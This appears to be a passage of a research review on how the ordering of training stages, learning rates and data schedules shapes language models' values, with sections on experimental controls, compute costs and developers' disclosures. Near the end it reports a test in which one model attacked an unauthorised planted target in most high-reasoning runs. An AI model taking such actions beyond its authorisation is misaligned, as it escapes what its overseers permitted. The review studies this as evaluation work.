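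The kind of further training could matter as much as when the original material appears in training. In another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, ordinary SFT greatly reduced compassion scores, while reinforcement learning with a reward for general helpfulness did not. The music experiments used only SFT-style training in the final stage, so they do not show whether early exposure would offer any extra protection under reinforcement learning.

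## Confounds, and the controls that address them

Two models trained on the same material in different orders usually differ in other ways. One may have trained on the material for longer, at a higher learning rate or more recently, and any of these could produce a difference in measured values that looks like an effect of order. A difference can also come from chance, or from a test that measures something besides values. Each of these explanations has a control, but none of the experiments so far used every control.

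### Dose

A comparison of early and late placement means little if one arm trained on more of the material. Arms should match in their number of loss-carrying tokens, those the model is trained to predict. Minder and colleagues matched this number by masking the loss on documents that returned only as context. Files of the same size can contain different numbers of these tokens. If replies make up 40% of the text, an arm trained to predict whole conversations gets two and a half times as many as an arm trained to predict only the assistant's replies. Arms should also make the same number of passes through the material, since a second pass adds to the token count but may teach less than the first. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text, so the closest equivalent is to match the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the number of updates.

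The rest of the data has to match as well. When the material moves from late to early in training, the ordinary text it displaces should move to the material's old position.

Two useful controls come from research on curricula, which present training examples in a planned order such as easy to hard. Some curricula change which examples the model trains on as well as their order. To separate these effects, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three curriculum runs had used before their best checkpoints, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models did better than models trained on all the data in random order, so part of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest examples. The original ordered runs did better still, which is evidence that order also helped. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) included a "random curriculum", in which the pool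 of training data grows over time as in a real curriculum, but the examples come in random order.

The choice of comparison arm can change the size of the measured effect. In *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026), a gradual shift from easy to hard problems beat the reverse order by 13.5 points in models with little pretraining, but beat an exposure-matched control, which used a fixed mixture of problems throughout, by only 3.9 points. Most of the 13.5-point gap therefore seems to reflect harm from the reverse order. With more pretraining, the gaps shrank to 2.3 and 0.2 points.

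If the arms can't be matched exactly on the amount of training material, the experimenter can measure how much the amount matters by training extra versions of one arm with half and twice as much. If doubling the amount changes the outcome by 1 point, a 20% mismatch is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap between placing the material early and placing it late.

### Learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so early material tends to change the weights more. This alone can reverse which order gives the higher value, as the earlier example with a single weight x showed. Stage A again pulls x toward 0 and stage B toward 1, but now the first stage closes 80% of the distance to its minimum and the second closes 20%. B then A ends at 0.64, and A then B ends at 0.2.

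B has over three times as much influence when it comes first, but its learning rate was also higher there. It closed 80% of the distance in the first position and only 20% in the second, so the result doesn't by itself show that early training has a stronger effect. To separate placement from learning rate, the experimenter has to train B at both rates in both positions. The table shows where x ends in each case, with A always getting the rate that B does not.

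| Placement | B at the high rate | B at the low rate |
|---|---|---|
| B first | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| B last | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Coming last adds 0.16 to B's influence at either rate, and the high rate adds 0.60 in either position. The original comparison was between the top left and bottom right cells, where B's advantage from coming last was hidden by the larger disadvantage of its low rate (0.16 − 0.60 = −0.44).

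Real networks won't split this neatly, but the ranking of schedules does reverse in practice. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs. In the main set, a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text continued for another 21 billion tokens, a fixed number of which were mathematical text. The experimenters either saved all the maths for the end, with no web text mixed in, or started it earlier and mixed it with web text. Early mixing gave the lower final loss on maths when the learning rate fell throughout this phase, but saving the maths for the end was better when the rate stayed constant.

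The learning rate schedule can confound the effect of data order. Each update is the learning rate times the gradient, so examples seen at a lower rate get less weight. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted so that the best text came last. Sorting clearly helped when the learning rate was constant, but it helped less when the rate decayed further or for longer.

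The shape of the learning rate's decline also matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tests raising the share of curated data over the last 10% of training under two schedules. This helped when the learning rate stayed at its peak until that point and then fell quickly, but it slightly hurt under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually from early on. By the cosine formula, the rate would already have fallen to about an eighth of its peak when the share of curated data rose.

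These experiments measured loss and general ability, but Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, studied something closer to a disposition. Chen fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems written under two incompatible conventions, both correct, and measured how often it answered in each. Ten arms used the same examples in different orders, from thorough mixing to all of one convention followed by all of the other. Across the eight more finely mixed arms, the share of correct answers in one convention varied by 4 percentage points under a cosine learning-rate schedule and by 22 points under a constant learning rate.

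The arm that trained on one convention and then the other was an exception. It gave about 87% of its correct answers in the later convention under the cosine schedule, and a constant learning rate made little difference. Chen derives an upper limit on the effect of order that is proportional to the length of the alternating blocks and to the most influence that any single moment of training has on the final weights. A falling learning rate reduces that influence enough to average out short blocks. In a stage swap, each block is half the run, so the effect of order can persist.

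Whether the learning rate is a confound depends on the question. A developer deciding where to put material in an existing pipeline can leave the rate as it is, because any model they train will have the same falling rate. A researcher who claims that values taught early become more deeply embedded has to rule out larger early training steps as the cause. Minder and colleagues' late arm trained on its reflections while the rate was falling to zero, so step size could explain some of the early arm's advantage. In the final stretch of Tice and colleagues' training, the rate rose again before it fell, which could have helped late placement.

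The learning rate in one stage can also change the effect of the next. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared pretraining with and without learning rate decay in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models pretrained at a constant rate did better after SFT. Two base models can therefore respond differently to the same post-training because their learning rate schedules differed, even if they saw the same data.

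Checkpoint studies have a similar problem, since neighbouring points on a curve come from different learning rates. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), which compares checkpoints within single runs, therefore kept the rate constant, although this led to a higher final loss.

### Recency

A model that trains on the material late is usually tested just after finishing it, whereas a model that trains on it early may have trained on billions of other tokens before the test. One control is to give every arm the same final stage of unrelated data. Another is to test at several delays after the material ends, and the two work best together. If late placement leads by 12 points at first, 5 points halfway through the final stage and 1 point at the end, the lead is a recency effect. If the gap falls from 12 points to 9 and stays there, part of the effect is more lasting.

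Models don't always retain the last training data best. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) took finished models and measured their loss on every batch they had trained on, in training order. Loss was lowest on the batches the models retained best, which often came before the end of training.

To test whether the curve could guide where to place data in training, they trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a blend rich in code. They trained ten models under each of three learning-rate schedules, putting the code blend in a different tenth of the run each time. Under every schedule, the loss on code was lowest when the blend was placed where the curve dipped. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position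 was before the drop.

The shape of the curve depends largely on how much each update contributes to the final weights. For AdamW, the most common optimizer, the weight of update i is

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ),

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights toward zero), and T is the last step. The first factor is the size of the update, and the rest show how much of it survives later training. The single-weight example follows the same pattern. B's influence was 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64 in the first position and 0.2 in the last. With a correction for how far training had progressed, Bergsma and colleagues could predict the shape of the curve before training, with a correlation of about 0.98 in models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

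This could explain a puzzling result from Llama 3. When Meta added a maths test's training problems at the very end of pretraining, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on that test improved but the 405-billion-parameter model's did not. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model's final phase lasted about three steps at a learning rate close to zero. So when material placed late has no effect, the model may have hardly learned it. Experimenters can check for this in advance by calculating the weights for each placement. But these weights describe how well a model retains text, and nobody has shown that they predict changes in values.

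Giving every model the same final stage may not remove every trace of the earlier order. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with made-up aliases that could not have appeared in the pretraining data. They then gave the model new questions about the aliases and averaged its activations for each set. The six averages lay in the order of training along one direction in activation space. A simple classifier distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases it had not been trained on.

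Two further tests examined what this direction represents. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set's average moved to the "most recent" end, so the direction does not simply reflect when the model was first trained on a set. Training on a set for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved its average further toward the recent end. A larger dose and more recent training can therefore shift the average in the same way, which is another reason to match dose first.

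Finally, they trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets shuffled together. This long common final stage removed most of the signal, but not all: the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment did not test whether the remaining trace affects behaviour. For behavioural comparisons, it is safer to test at several delays than to assume that one common stage has removed recency differences between the arms.

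### Chance variation between runs

*PolyPythias* is the largest public set of pretraining runs repeated with new seeds. It adds 45 runs to the Pythia suite, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the training data.

Average accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, but individual answers were not. Agreement between models with different seeds was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, a score of 0.5 means they gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. A difference between two arms on a handful of dilemmas is therefore weak evidence, even if the overall scores are stable.

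Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in loss and lower final accuracy. If one run in five does this, an experiment with one run in each of two arms has a 36% chance of including at least one such run. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. The developers attribute this mainly to unreliable tests, such as those with too few questions, so better measurement would reduce some of the apparent variation.

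Fine-tuning results also vary with the order in which the data is shuffled. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, Sweeney (2026) trained a small Llama model 25 times on each of two mixtures of maths and code, using different shuffles. At the lowest of three learning rates, a comparison based on one run per mixture would have ranked the mixtures incorrectly 16.5% of the time. At the highest, where the average difference was small relative to the noise, this rose to 43.7%. Fixing the seed makes such a comparison reproducible but doesn't show how large the noise is.

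Sweeney also gives the standard formula for the number of runs needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 4.4 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes 4 runs per arm, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 13.

The value of 4.4 comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The study repeated one configuration with three seeds, and the variation between them exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe that it tested. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for σ is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Other outcomes barely varied between the same runs; for example, all three models always reasoned in Greek. An experimenter therefore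 has to estimate σ separately for each disposition.

Many studies report error bars over test prompts or sampled answers instead. These show how much a particular model's score might change with other prompts, or if it answered again. They contain no information about how a second model trained on the same schedule would score. For two arms with R runs each and n prompts per run, the variance of the difference is roughly

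2σ²/R + 2s²/(Rn),

where s is the standard deviation between answers within a run. More prompts shrink only the second term.

Suppose two models, one from each arm, give way to a false claim on about 30% of 1,000 prompts. Counting only variation across prompts, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2 points, so an 8-point gap looks highly significant. But if σ, the standard deviation between training runs, is 4.4 points, the full standard error is about 6.5 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. Using 100,000 prompts would reduce the standard error only to 6.2 points. The error bars in Huang and colleagues' study of rebound cover variation between runs, because the study's seeds changed the order and selection of the training data.

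### Ability and format

During pretraining, a model's score on a values test can change only because the model starts to understand the questions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge in a similar order across model families, and that simpler skills emerge before the ones that depend on them. A value may therefore seem to appear at the same point in several models because that is when they learn a skill the test requires.

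In *PolyPythias*, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after some 1,000 steps and then fell to 0.5. The peak probably arose because early models all gave the same default answer, not because of a shared opinion that later broke down. In the same period, a strong preference for male words appeared just as the models were learning grammatical gender. A checkpoint that can't yet match "she" to "Mary" can hardly show a gender bias, whatever is in its training data.

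The control for comprehension, as in Huang and Cai's screen, is a set of questions with known answers that should require the same skills as the values test. If the values question is whether a doctor should tell a patient bad news, the control might ask which of two doctors in a story did tell the patient. The experimenter compares checkpoints only from the point where they pass the control. Finished models from different arms also need the control, because changing the schedule can affect comprehension.

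Test format can also confound results, because material recast as conversations for SFT has an advantage on a test in chat format. In Chen's experiment, the share of correct answers in one convention ranged from 4% to 87% across twelve arrangements of the same data. A benchmark that accepted only that convention would have made order seem to have a huge effect on ability, but accuracy under either convention varied by less than 10% between arrangements. When the prompt stated which convention to use, the effect of order nearly disappeared.

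A test of ability can accept every correct form of an answer. Values are harder to score, because the choice between two acceptable answers may be exactly what the experimenter wants to measure. The score should still not depend on the form in which the model expresses its choice. A model that criticizes an essay in the last sentence of its response is as candid as one that opens with the criticism, but an automatic scorer that reads only the opening would score them differently. Testing every arm in both document and chat format, with several wordings of each answer, shows whether a gap depends on the form. Chen cites work by Janeiro and colleagues in which models with identical knowledge differed by over two points because of answer phrasing alone, and by less than one point once the test included several paraphrases. Refusals need a separate count, since one change in caution can look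 like a change in many values.

### Many outcomes at once

A value ranking can contain hundreds of scores. If an experimenter tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the schedule affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the same text samples by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs, and compared each order with random shuffling on a set of narrow grammar tests.

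Most tests showed no clear difference. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question structure by about 9 points on average and on causative sentences by 4 to 5 points. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points. Sorting by age of learning had no consistent effect. The gain on the question structure was largest in the smallest models and absent at 410 million parameters.

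These could be real effects on a few skills. Reversing the verb order removed much of its general accuracy advantage, so the direction of sorting evidently matters. However, the researchers trained three seeds only for the 14- and 31-million-parameter models, and chance would also produce a few large differences among many tests. Sorting also changed when each type of source appeared in training, with computer code arriving early in the frequency order, so the cause may not be word frequency itself. If the 14-point loss is real, it could also distort a values questionnaire that uses phrases like "at least", because the models in one arm would interpret the questions less accurately.

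The simplest protection against false alarms is to name one primary outcome before training and treat the rest as exploratory. If several outcomes matter equally, the experimenter can use a stricter threshold, such as 0.25% for each of 20 tests, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%. A surprising result on an exploratory outcome needs to be confirmed with new training runs, because testing the same models on new prompts would not rule out a chance difference between them.

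### A design for a two-stage swap

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether SFT examples that reward candour have a more lasting influence when they come before SFT on mathematics or after it. The following design includes all of these controls, with illustrative numbers.

**Arms.** Every arm starts from the same base model, after a short SFT stage that teaches only the answer format.

| Arm | First stage | Second stage |
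|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candour, high rate | Maths, low rate |
| 2 | Candour, low rate | Maths, high rate |
| 3 | Maths, low rate | Candour, high rate |
| 4 | Maths, high rate | Candour, low rate |
| 5 | Candour and maths mixed, medium rate | The same mixture, medium rate |
| 6 | Neutral conversations, high rate | Maths, low rate |

The first four arms combine each placement with each learning rate. Arm 5 shows whether separating the stages matters, and arm 6 shows whether the candour examples have any effect.

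**Matching.** The candour block, the maths block and the neutral conversations in arm 6 each contain 20 million loss-carrying tokens. All arms use the same chat format, batch size and number of passes. The researcher resets the optimizer at every stage boundary in every arm, and saves the sequence of examples each model actually trained on.

**Seeds.** Ten pilot runs of arm 1 provide an estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If that estimate is 3 points, and 5 points is the smallest difference that would matter in practice, the standard sample-size formula gives six runs per arm. Eight is safer because, even with ten pilot runs, the true standard deviation could be between about 2 and 5.5 points. Every arm uses the same eight seeds, so the arms can be compared within each seed.

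**Common final stage.** All arms then train on the same 40 million tokens of ordinary conversation, in the same order for a given seed, while the learning rate falls to zero.

**Test timing.** The researcher tests each model before the final stage, a quarter of the way through it, and at its end. For the first two tests, the researcher averages three neighbouring checkpoints to reduce the effect of abrupt swings. The primary outcome is the final percentage of candid choices on 1,000 new dilemmas where candour conflicts with pleasing the user. The researcher also uses control questions to check comprehension and counts refusals separately.

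**Decision rule.** For each seed, the researcher subtracts the average score of arms 1 and 2 (candour first) from the average of arms 3 and 4 (candour last). The eight differences give a mean and a 95% confidence interval. The researcher writes down what each result would mean before training starts:

- If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, any effect of placement is too small to matter.
- If the interval extends beyond that range but excludes zero, placement has a lasting effect, provided that the direction is the same at both candour rates.
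- If the two candour rates give clear effects in opposite directions, the best placement depends on the learning rate, and the average means little.
- If a gap is clear before the final stage but the interval at the end lies between −5 and 5, the gap was mostly a recency effect.
- If the arms differ by more than 2 points on the control questions, the result does not count as evidence about candour.
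- Anything else is inconclusive.

Writing the rule down first prevents the researcher from choosing an explanation to fit the result. Chen recorded predictions about three mechanisms in advance, along with the thresholds for judging them, and all three failed.

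## What the experiments cost, and cheaper substitutes

Extra seeds and matched learning rates multiply the number of training runs, and few research groups can afford to repeat pretraining many times. An experiment's cost depends mainly on how early in training its arms have to diverge.

### The cost of one run

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. The rule leaves out some work, such as the comparisons between tokens in a long text. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can train models, reports about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations for a run with 1.07 billion parameters and 31.4 billion tokens. The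 rule gives 2.0 × 10²⁰, probably in part because that parameter count excludes the embedding tables, which convert tokens into numbers.

The table applies the rule to three of the pretraining experiments. The last column assumes a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, and the costs scale in proportion to that price.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
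| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 20,000 | $60,000 |
| Minder and colleagues, larger | 3 billion | 500 billion | 9.0 × 10²¹ | 6,300 | $19,000 |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 4,700 (estimate) | $14,000 |
| Minder and colleagues, smaller | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 790 | $2,400 |

(The estimate for Sam and colleagues is six times the figure in the bottom row, since both runs used the same architecture.)

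The reported hours fit the rule. Tice and colleagues' 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips imply about 316 trillion operations per second per chip. Minder and colleagues measured 382 to 415 trillion on the similar GH200, around 40% of that chip's theoretical maximum.

Preparing the data can take more compute than a training run. Minder and colleagues spent about 13,000 GPU-hours generating their reflections, enough to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model twice. They chose the generator partly to save compute. They estimated that annotating twice as many documents would take between 10,800 and 1.7 million GPU-hours, depending on the generator. But the reflections could be reused to train the same arms again with a new seed.

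### How designs multiply

Four stages that can go in any position have 24 possible orders, so running each order with three seeds takes 72 runs. If every run included pretraining at Tice and colleagues' scale, the experiment would take 1.44 million GPU-hours and cost $4.3 million. It would take more than a year on 160 GPUs, the number Minder and colleagues used for their larger model. Testing each order at two doses would double these totals.

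Most questions need far fewer runs. If one stage has to come first, 6 orders remain, and a researcher with a specific hypothesis may need only 2. Reordering post-training also takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. The candour experiment outlined earlier, with 48 main runs and 10 pilot runs, would take about 600 GPU-hours, a tenth of what one of Minder and colleagues' larger pretraining runs used. This estimate assumes an 8-billion-parameter model, 160 million tokens per run (counting prompts) and 200 trillion operations per second per GPU.

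Reinforcement learning takes more compute than the 6ND estimate, because the model also has to generate the answers it learns from. The GRPO stage in *Singularity-Bench* runs for up to five hours on four GPUs, or 20 GPU-hours. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ran reinforcement learning ten times from each of eight pretraining checkpoints, twice with correct rewards and eight times with random ones. At 20 GPU-hours per run, those 80 runs would take 1,600 GPU-hours. A time limit makes compute use predictable, but it is a poor way to match experimental arms, because a model that writes longer answers completes fewer updates in five hours.

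### Sharing the early part of a run

Arms that are identical up to some point can share a checkpoint from that point. An arm that branches off after a fraction f of training takes only 1 − f of a full run's compute.

Tice and colleagues started their midtraining arms from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint, which they took from an earlier project. Each arm therefore needed only 50 billion new tokens out of the 550 billion in a full run, which is 9% of the run, or about 1,800 GPU-hours. The final-stretch arms needed 1 billion more tokens after midtraining, or about 36 GPU-hours. The compute for one full run could train 11 midtraining arms or 550 final-stretch arms.

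Minder and colleagues trained three of their five main arms in full and branched the other two just before the learning rate began to fall. At the larger scale this took about 22,700 GPU-hours, compared with about 34,000 without sharing the earlier training. Padding reduced the saving because it made each branch use 1,900 GPU-hours, about three times as many as the ordinary final phase it replaced.

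Branching saves less compute when the arms diverge early. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the models that started on safety data after 20% or 60% of training could have branched from the model trained only on safe text. The four arms would then have used the compute of 3.2 full runs (1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 1) instead of 4.

In post-training, the same idea can cut the number of training stages by more than half. For one model and one pair of groups, Liu and colleagues' main experiment covers five paths with 11 final mixtures each. Training every path separately would take 121 stages, but only 55 are needed if the paths share their evenly split early stages.

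Branching can't test the effect of material introduced before the branch point, so testing values taught from the first token always requires at least one full run for the early arm, and another for each new seed.

Branching from a shared checkpoint also gives a misleading picture of chance variation. Ten midtraining runs from one checkpoint take less compute than a full run, and their spread shows how much midtraining varies, but all ten share the quirks of that one pretraining run. Most of this shared effect cancels out between two late arms, so branching compares them precisely. It doesn't cancel between a late arm and an early one, because these come from different pretraining runs. If the standard deviation is 4 points between pretraining runs and 2 points between midtraining runs, averaging ten branches reduces the midtraining part to 0.6 points but leaves the pretraining part at 4.

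A result from one checkpoint may not hold for others. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, two Olmo 3 checkpoints responded very differently to the same fine-tuning, so branching from several checkpoints is safer, preferably from separate pretraining runs.

### The cost of testing checkpoints

Tracking needs no new training when the checkpoints are public. The number of answers is

queries × samples per query × checkpoints.

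Sun and colleagues' test of Olmo 3's values has 43,960 queries. The table gives rough costs for a small and a large experiment that run this test on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Samples per query | Checkpoints | Answers | Generating them | Judging them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 219,800 | 5 GPU-hours ($15) | $220 |
| 5 | 100 | 22 million | 510 GPU-hours ($1,500) | $22,000 |

These figures assume 600 tokens for each query and its answer combined, and 2 operations per parameter for each token, since nothing is being trained. They also assume 100 trillion operations per second, or about 10% of the chip's maximum. Minder and colleagues got 5–15% when generating their reflections. The judge model reads 1,000 tokens per answer, at an assumed $1 per million tokens.

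Judging accounts for most of the cost, and in the large design it costs more than pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which compares models' stated values with their actions, reports a similar imbalance. Running the open models took about 2 GPU-hours, but the study also made 68,500 paid calls to commercial models for judging and generating some of the answers.

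Storage is a smaller expense. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint takes up 14 gigabytes, so a hundred take up 1.4 terabytes. Saving the optimizer state too typically brings each checkpoint to about 100 gigabytes.

Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers removes the need for a judge. Huang and Cai did this at all 741 of their checkpoints and sampled written replies only at selected ones. Their main measure of giving way to a stated opinion uses 12 prompts per moral account, covering two planted verdicts, two answer orders, and three user turns (two opposing wordings and a neutral remark). With 240 accounts, that makes 2,880 short readings per checkpoint, which take a 7-billion-parameter model a minute or two. However, the probabilities matched the sampled replies less well for some base models and intermediate stages.

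Using earlier results to choose which items to compare can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of grafting beliefs across checkpoints, measures preferences among 500 items. These form 124,750 possible pairs, but the study makes only 12,500 comparisons per model, choosing new pairs as results come in.

A test can also be too small. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 16 Olmo 3 checkpoints for tendencies such as seeking power as a means to other goals. Each checkpoint answered 76 tasks once, and two judge models scored the 1,216 answers. This takes little compute, but a rate of 30% on 76 tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest change between stages.

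With a fixed budget, testing more checkpoints is often better than asking more questions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that differences of a few points on a grammar test were smaller than the variation between checkpoints of the same run. Five or six of 12 differences changed sign depending on the checkpoints used, so the study averages over the second half of training. Suppose scores vary between neighbouring checkpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points. Putting all 43,960 queries to one checkpoint leaves a standard error of about 3 points. Putting a tenth of them to each of ten checkpoints uses the same number of queries and reduces the error to about 1 point, if the checkpoints vary independently.

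### Small models as substitutes

Using a small model is the most obvious way to save money. Minder and colleagues' smaller runs cost an eighth as much as their larger ones, and Reblitz-Richardson's tests of OLMo activations took about six hours on an Apple graphics processor.

The main risk of using a smaller model is missing an effect that grows with scale. The early advantage that Minder and colleagues found on the moral dilemmas, for example, was about 4 points in the smaller runs and 19 in the larger ones. If the standard deviation between training runs were 3 points at both scales, reliably detecting the 4-point gap would take nine small runs in each arm, or about 7,100 GPU-hours per arm. A 19-point gap would be clear from one larger run per arm, which takes 6,300 GPU-hours, so the small model would have saved no compute. If the effect were the same size at both scales, the small model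 would need an eighth of the compute.

A small model may also be too weak for a test to give useful results. The Technology Innovation Institute describes this problem for ordinary benchmarks in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, its announcement of a competition to design better tests for early training. Models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters score near chance throughout their first 200 billion training tokens, and larger models don't reliably beat smaller ones. Minder and colleagues compared answer probabilities partly because their models often hedged or refused when writing freely. Tice and colleagues trained several modest models instead of fewer capable ones, which let them compare more kinds of data but ruled out tests that require tool use or long tasks.

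Small models are still useful for finding faults in an experiment's design and estimating how much results vary between seeds. Running the most important comparison at three or more model sizes would show whether an effect grows with size, though the trend could change at larger scales.

Even the largest of these experiments used far less compute than training a major model. By the 6ND rule, pretraining Apertus 70B on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 275 times as many as one of Tice and colleagues' runs. The gap to the strongest commercial models is probably widening. Minder and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train frontier models grows at least fourfold a year. If that pace has continued, the ratio of frontier compute to that of a fixed-size experiment grows at least 16-fold every two years.

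Public supercomputers have made the larger experiments possible. Minder and colleagues used Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, through the Swiss AI Initiative. Tice and colleagues used Isambard, at the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, and had private support, but lacked the resources to repeat pretraining with several seeds.

Both groups released their models, and Minder and colleagues also released their pretraining checkpoints, so other researchers can apply the same reinforcement learning to the early and late models, or fine-tune them on examples that contradict the constitution, without paying to repeat the pretraining.

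## What frontier developers disclose about their training schedules

Nearly all of these experiments used models whose developers published the checkpoints, the training data or both. The companies with the strongest models publish much less, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the findings apply to the systems most people use.

To study schedule effects in a released model, an outsider needs:

- the order of the stages and the objective of each;
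- the kind and amount of data in each stage, including when any material about values first appears;
- checkpoints, at least from either side of each stage boundary;
- results from the same behavioural tests at each of those checkpoints.

The first two items are enough to imitate a schedule in a small model, and the other two allow researchers to track a model's values across checkpoints. Measuring the effect of a schedule still requires a second training run, so someone needs both the data and the compute to repeat part of the training.

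### What full release makes possible

Olmo 3 provides the first three items, which let anyone produce the fourth. These helped Goodfire study the model's preference data. Leon Bergen, one of the study's main authors, told Ai2 that the team "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. They could change one component, retrain and compare the result with the official checkpoint.

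Access to the data also revealed changes that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with a group of prompts asking for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the nearby fish. An outsider with only the finished model would have had to guess that this behaviour existed before measuring it, and could not then have traced it to a training stage.

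Partial disclosure can also be useful. Meta published how long the final phase of training lasted for its largest Llama 3 model and how the learning rate fell. These details let Bergsma and colleagues explain why late maths data had no effect on the model, without needing the data or the intermediate checkpoints.

Details of training schedules are becoming harder to find. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

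### How OpenAI and Anthropic describe their training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long but covers the order of training in one sentence. After pretraining, the model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" intended to make it an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The training data was a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models.

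The sentence links the constitution to post-training but doesn't rule out that Anthropic also used related material earlier. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude resembles the early or the late arm in Minder and colleagues' experiment. The next release, Claude Fable 5.2, did not clear this up. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between its system card's account of training and those in earlier cards. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* had listed the training data and methods of the previous generation, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as undisclosed.

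The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtered, diverse datasets and reinforcement learning, but does not give the order of the training stages. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports improvements in alignment "spanning the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning", so it evidently changed both the pretraining data and how it rewarded answers. It also says it built new protections for teenage users into post-training. The card does not specify how much alignment-related data pretraining included or when the model trained on it.

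| What an outsider needs | Olmo 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage order | Complete, with recipes | Stages mentioned, no full sequence | Pretraining, then post-training |
| Data in each stage | The data itself | Only a total: over 10 trillion text tokens | Types of source, not split by stage |
| Checkpoints | Public | A near-final version for one outside tester | Different versions for outside testers |
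| Behaviour by stage | Anyone can measure it | A few tendencies over the course of training | A few observations from post-training |

Without details of the training schedule, large changes in behaviour between models are hard to explain. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target that the models were not authorised to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to target this test, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Since OpenAI changed both the pretraining data and the reinforcement learning, the improvement could have come from either or both.

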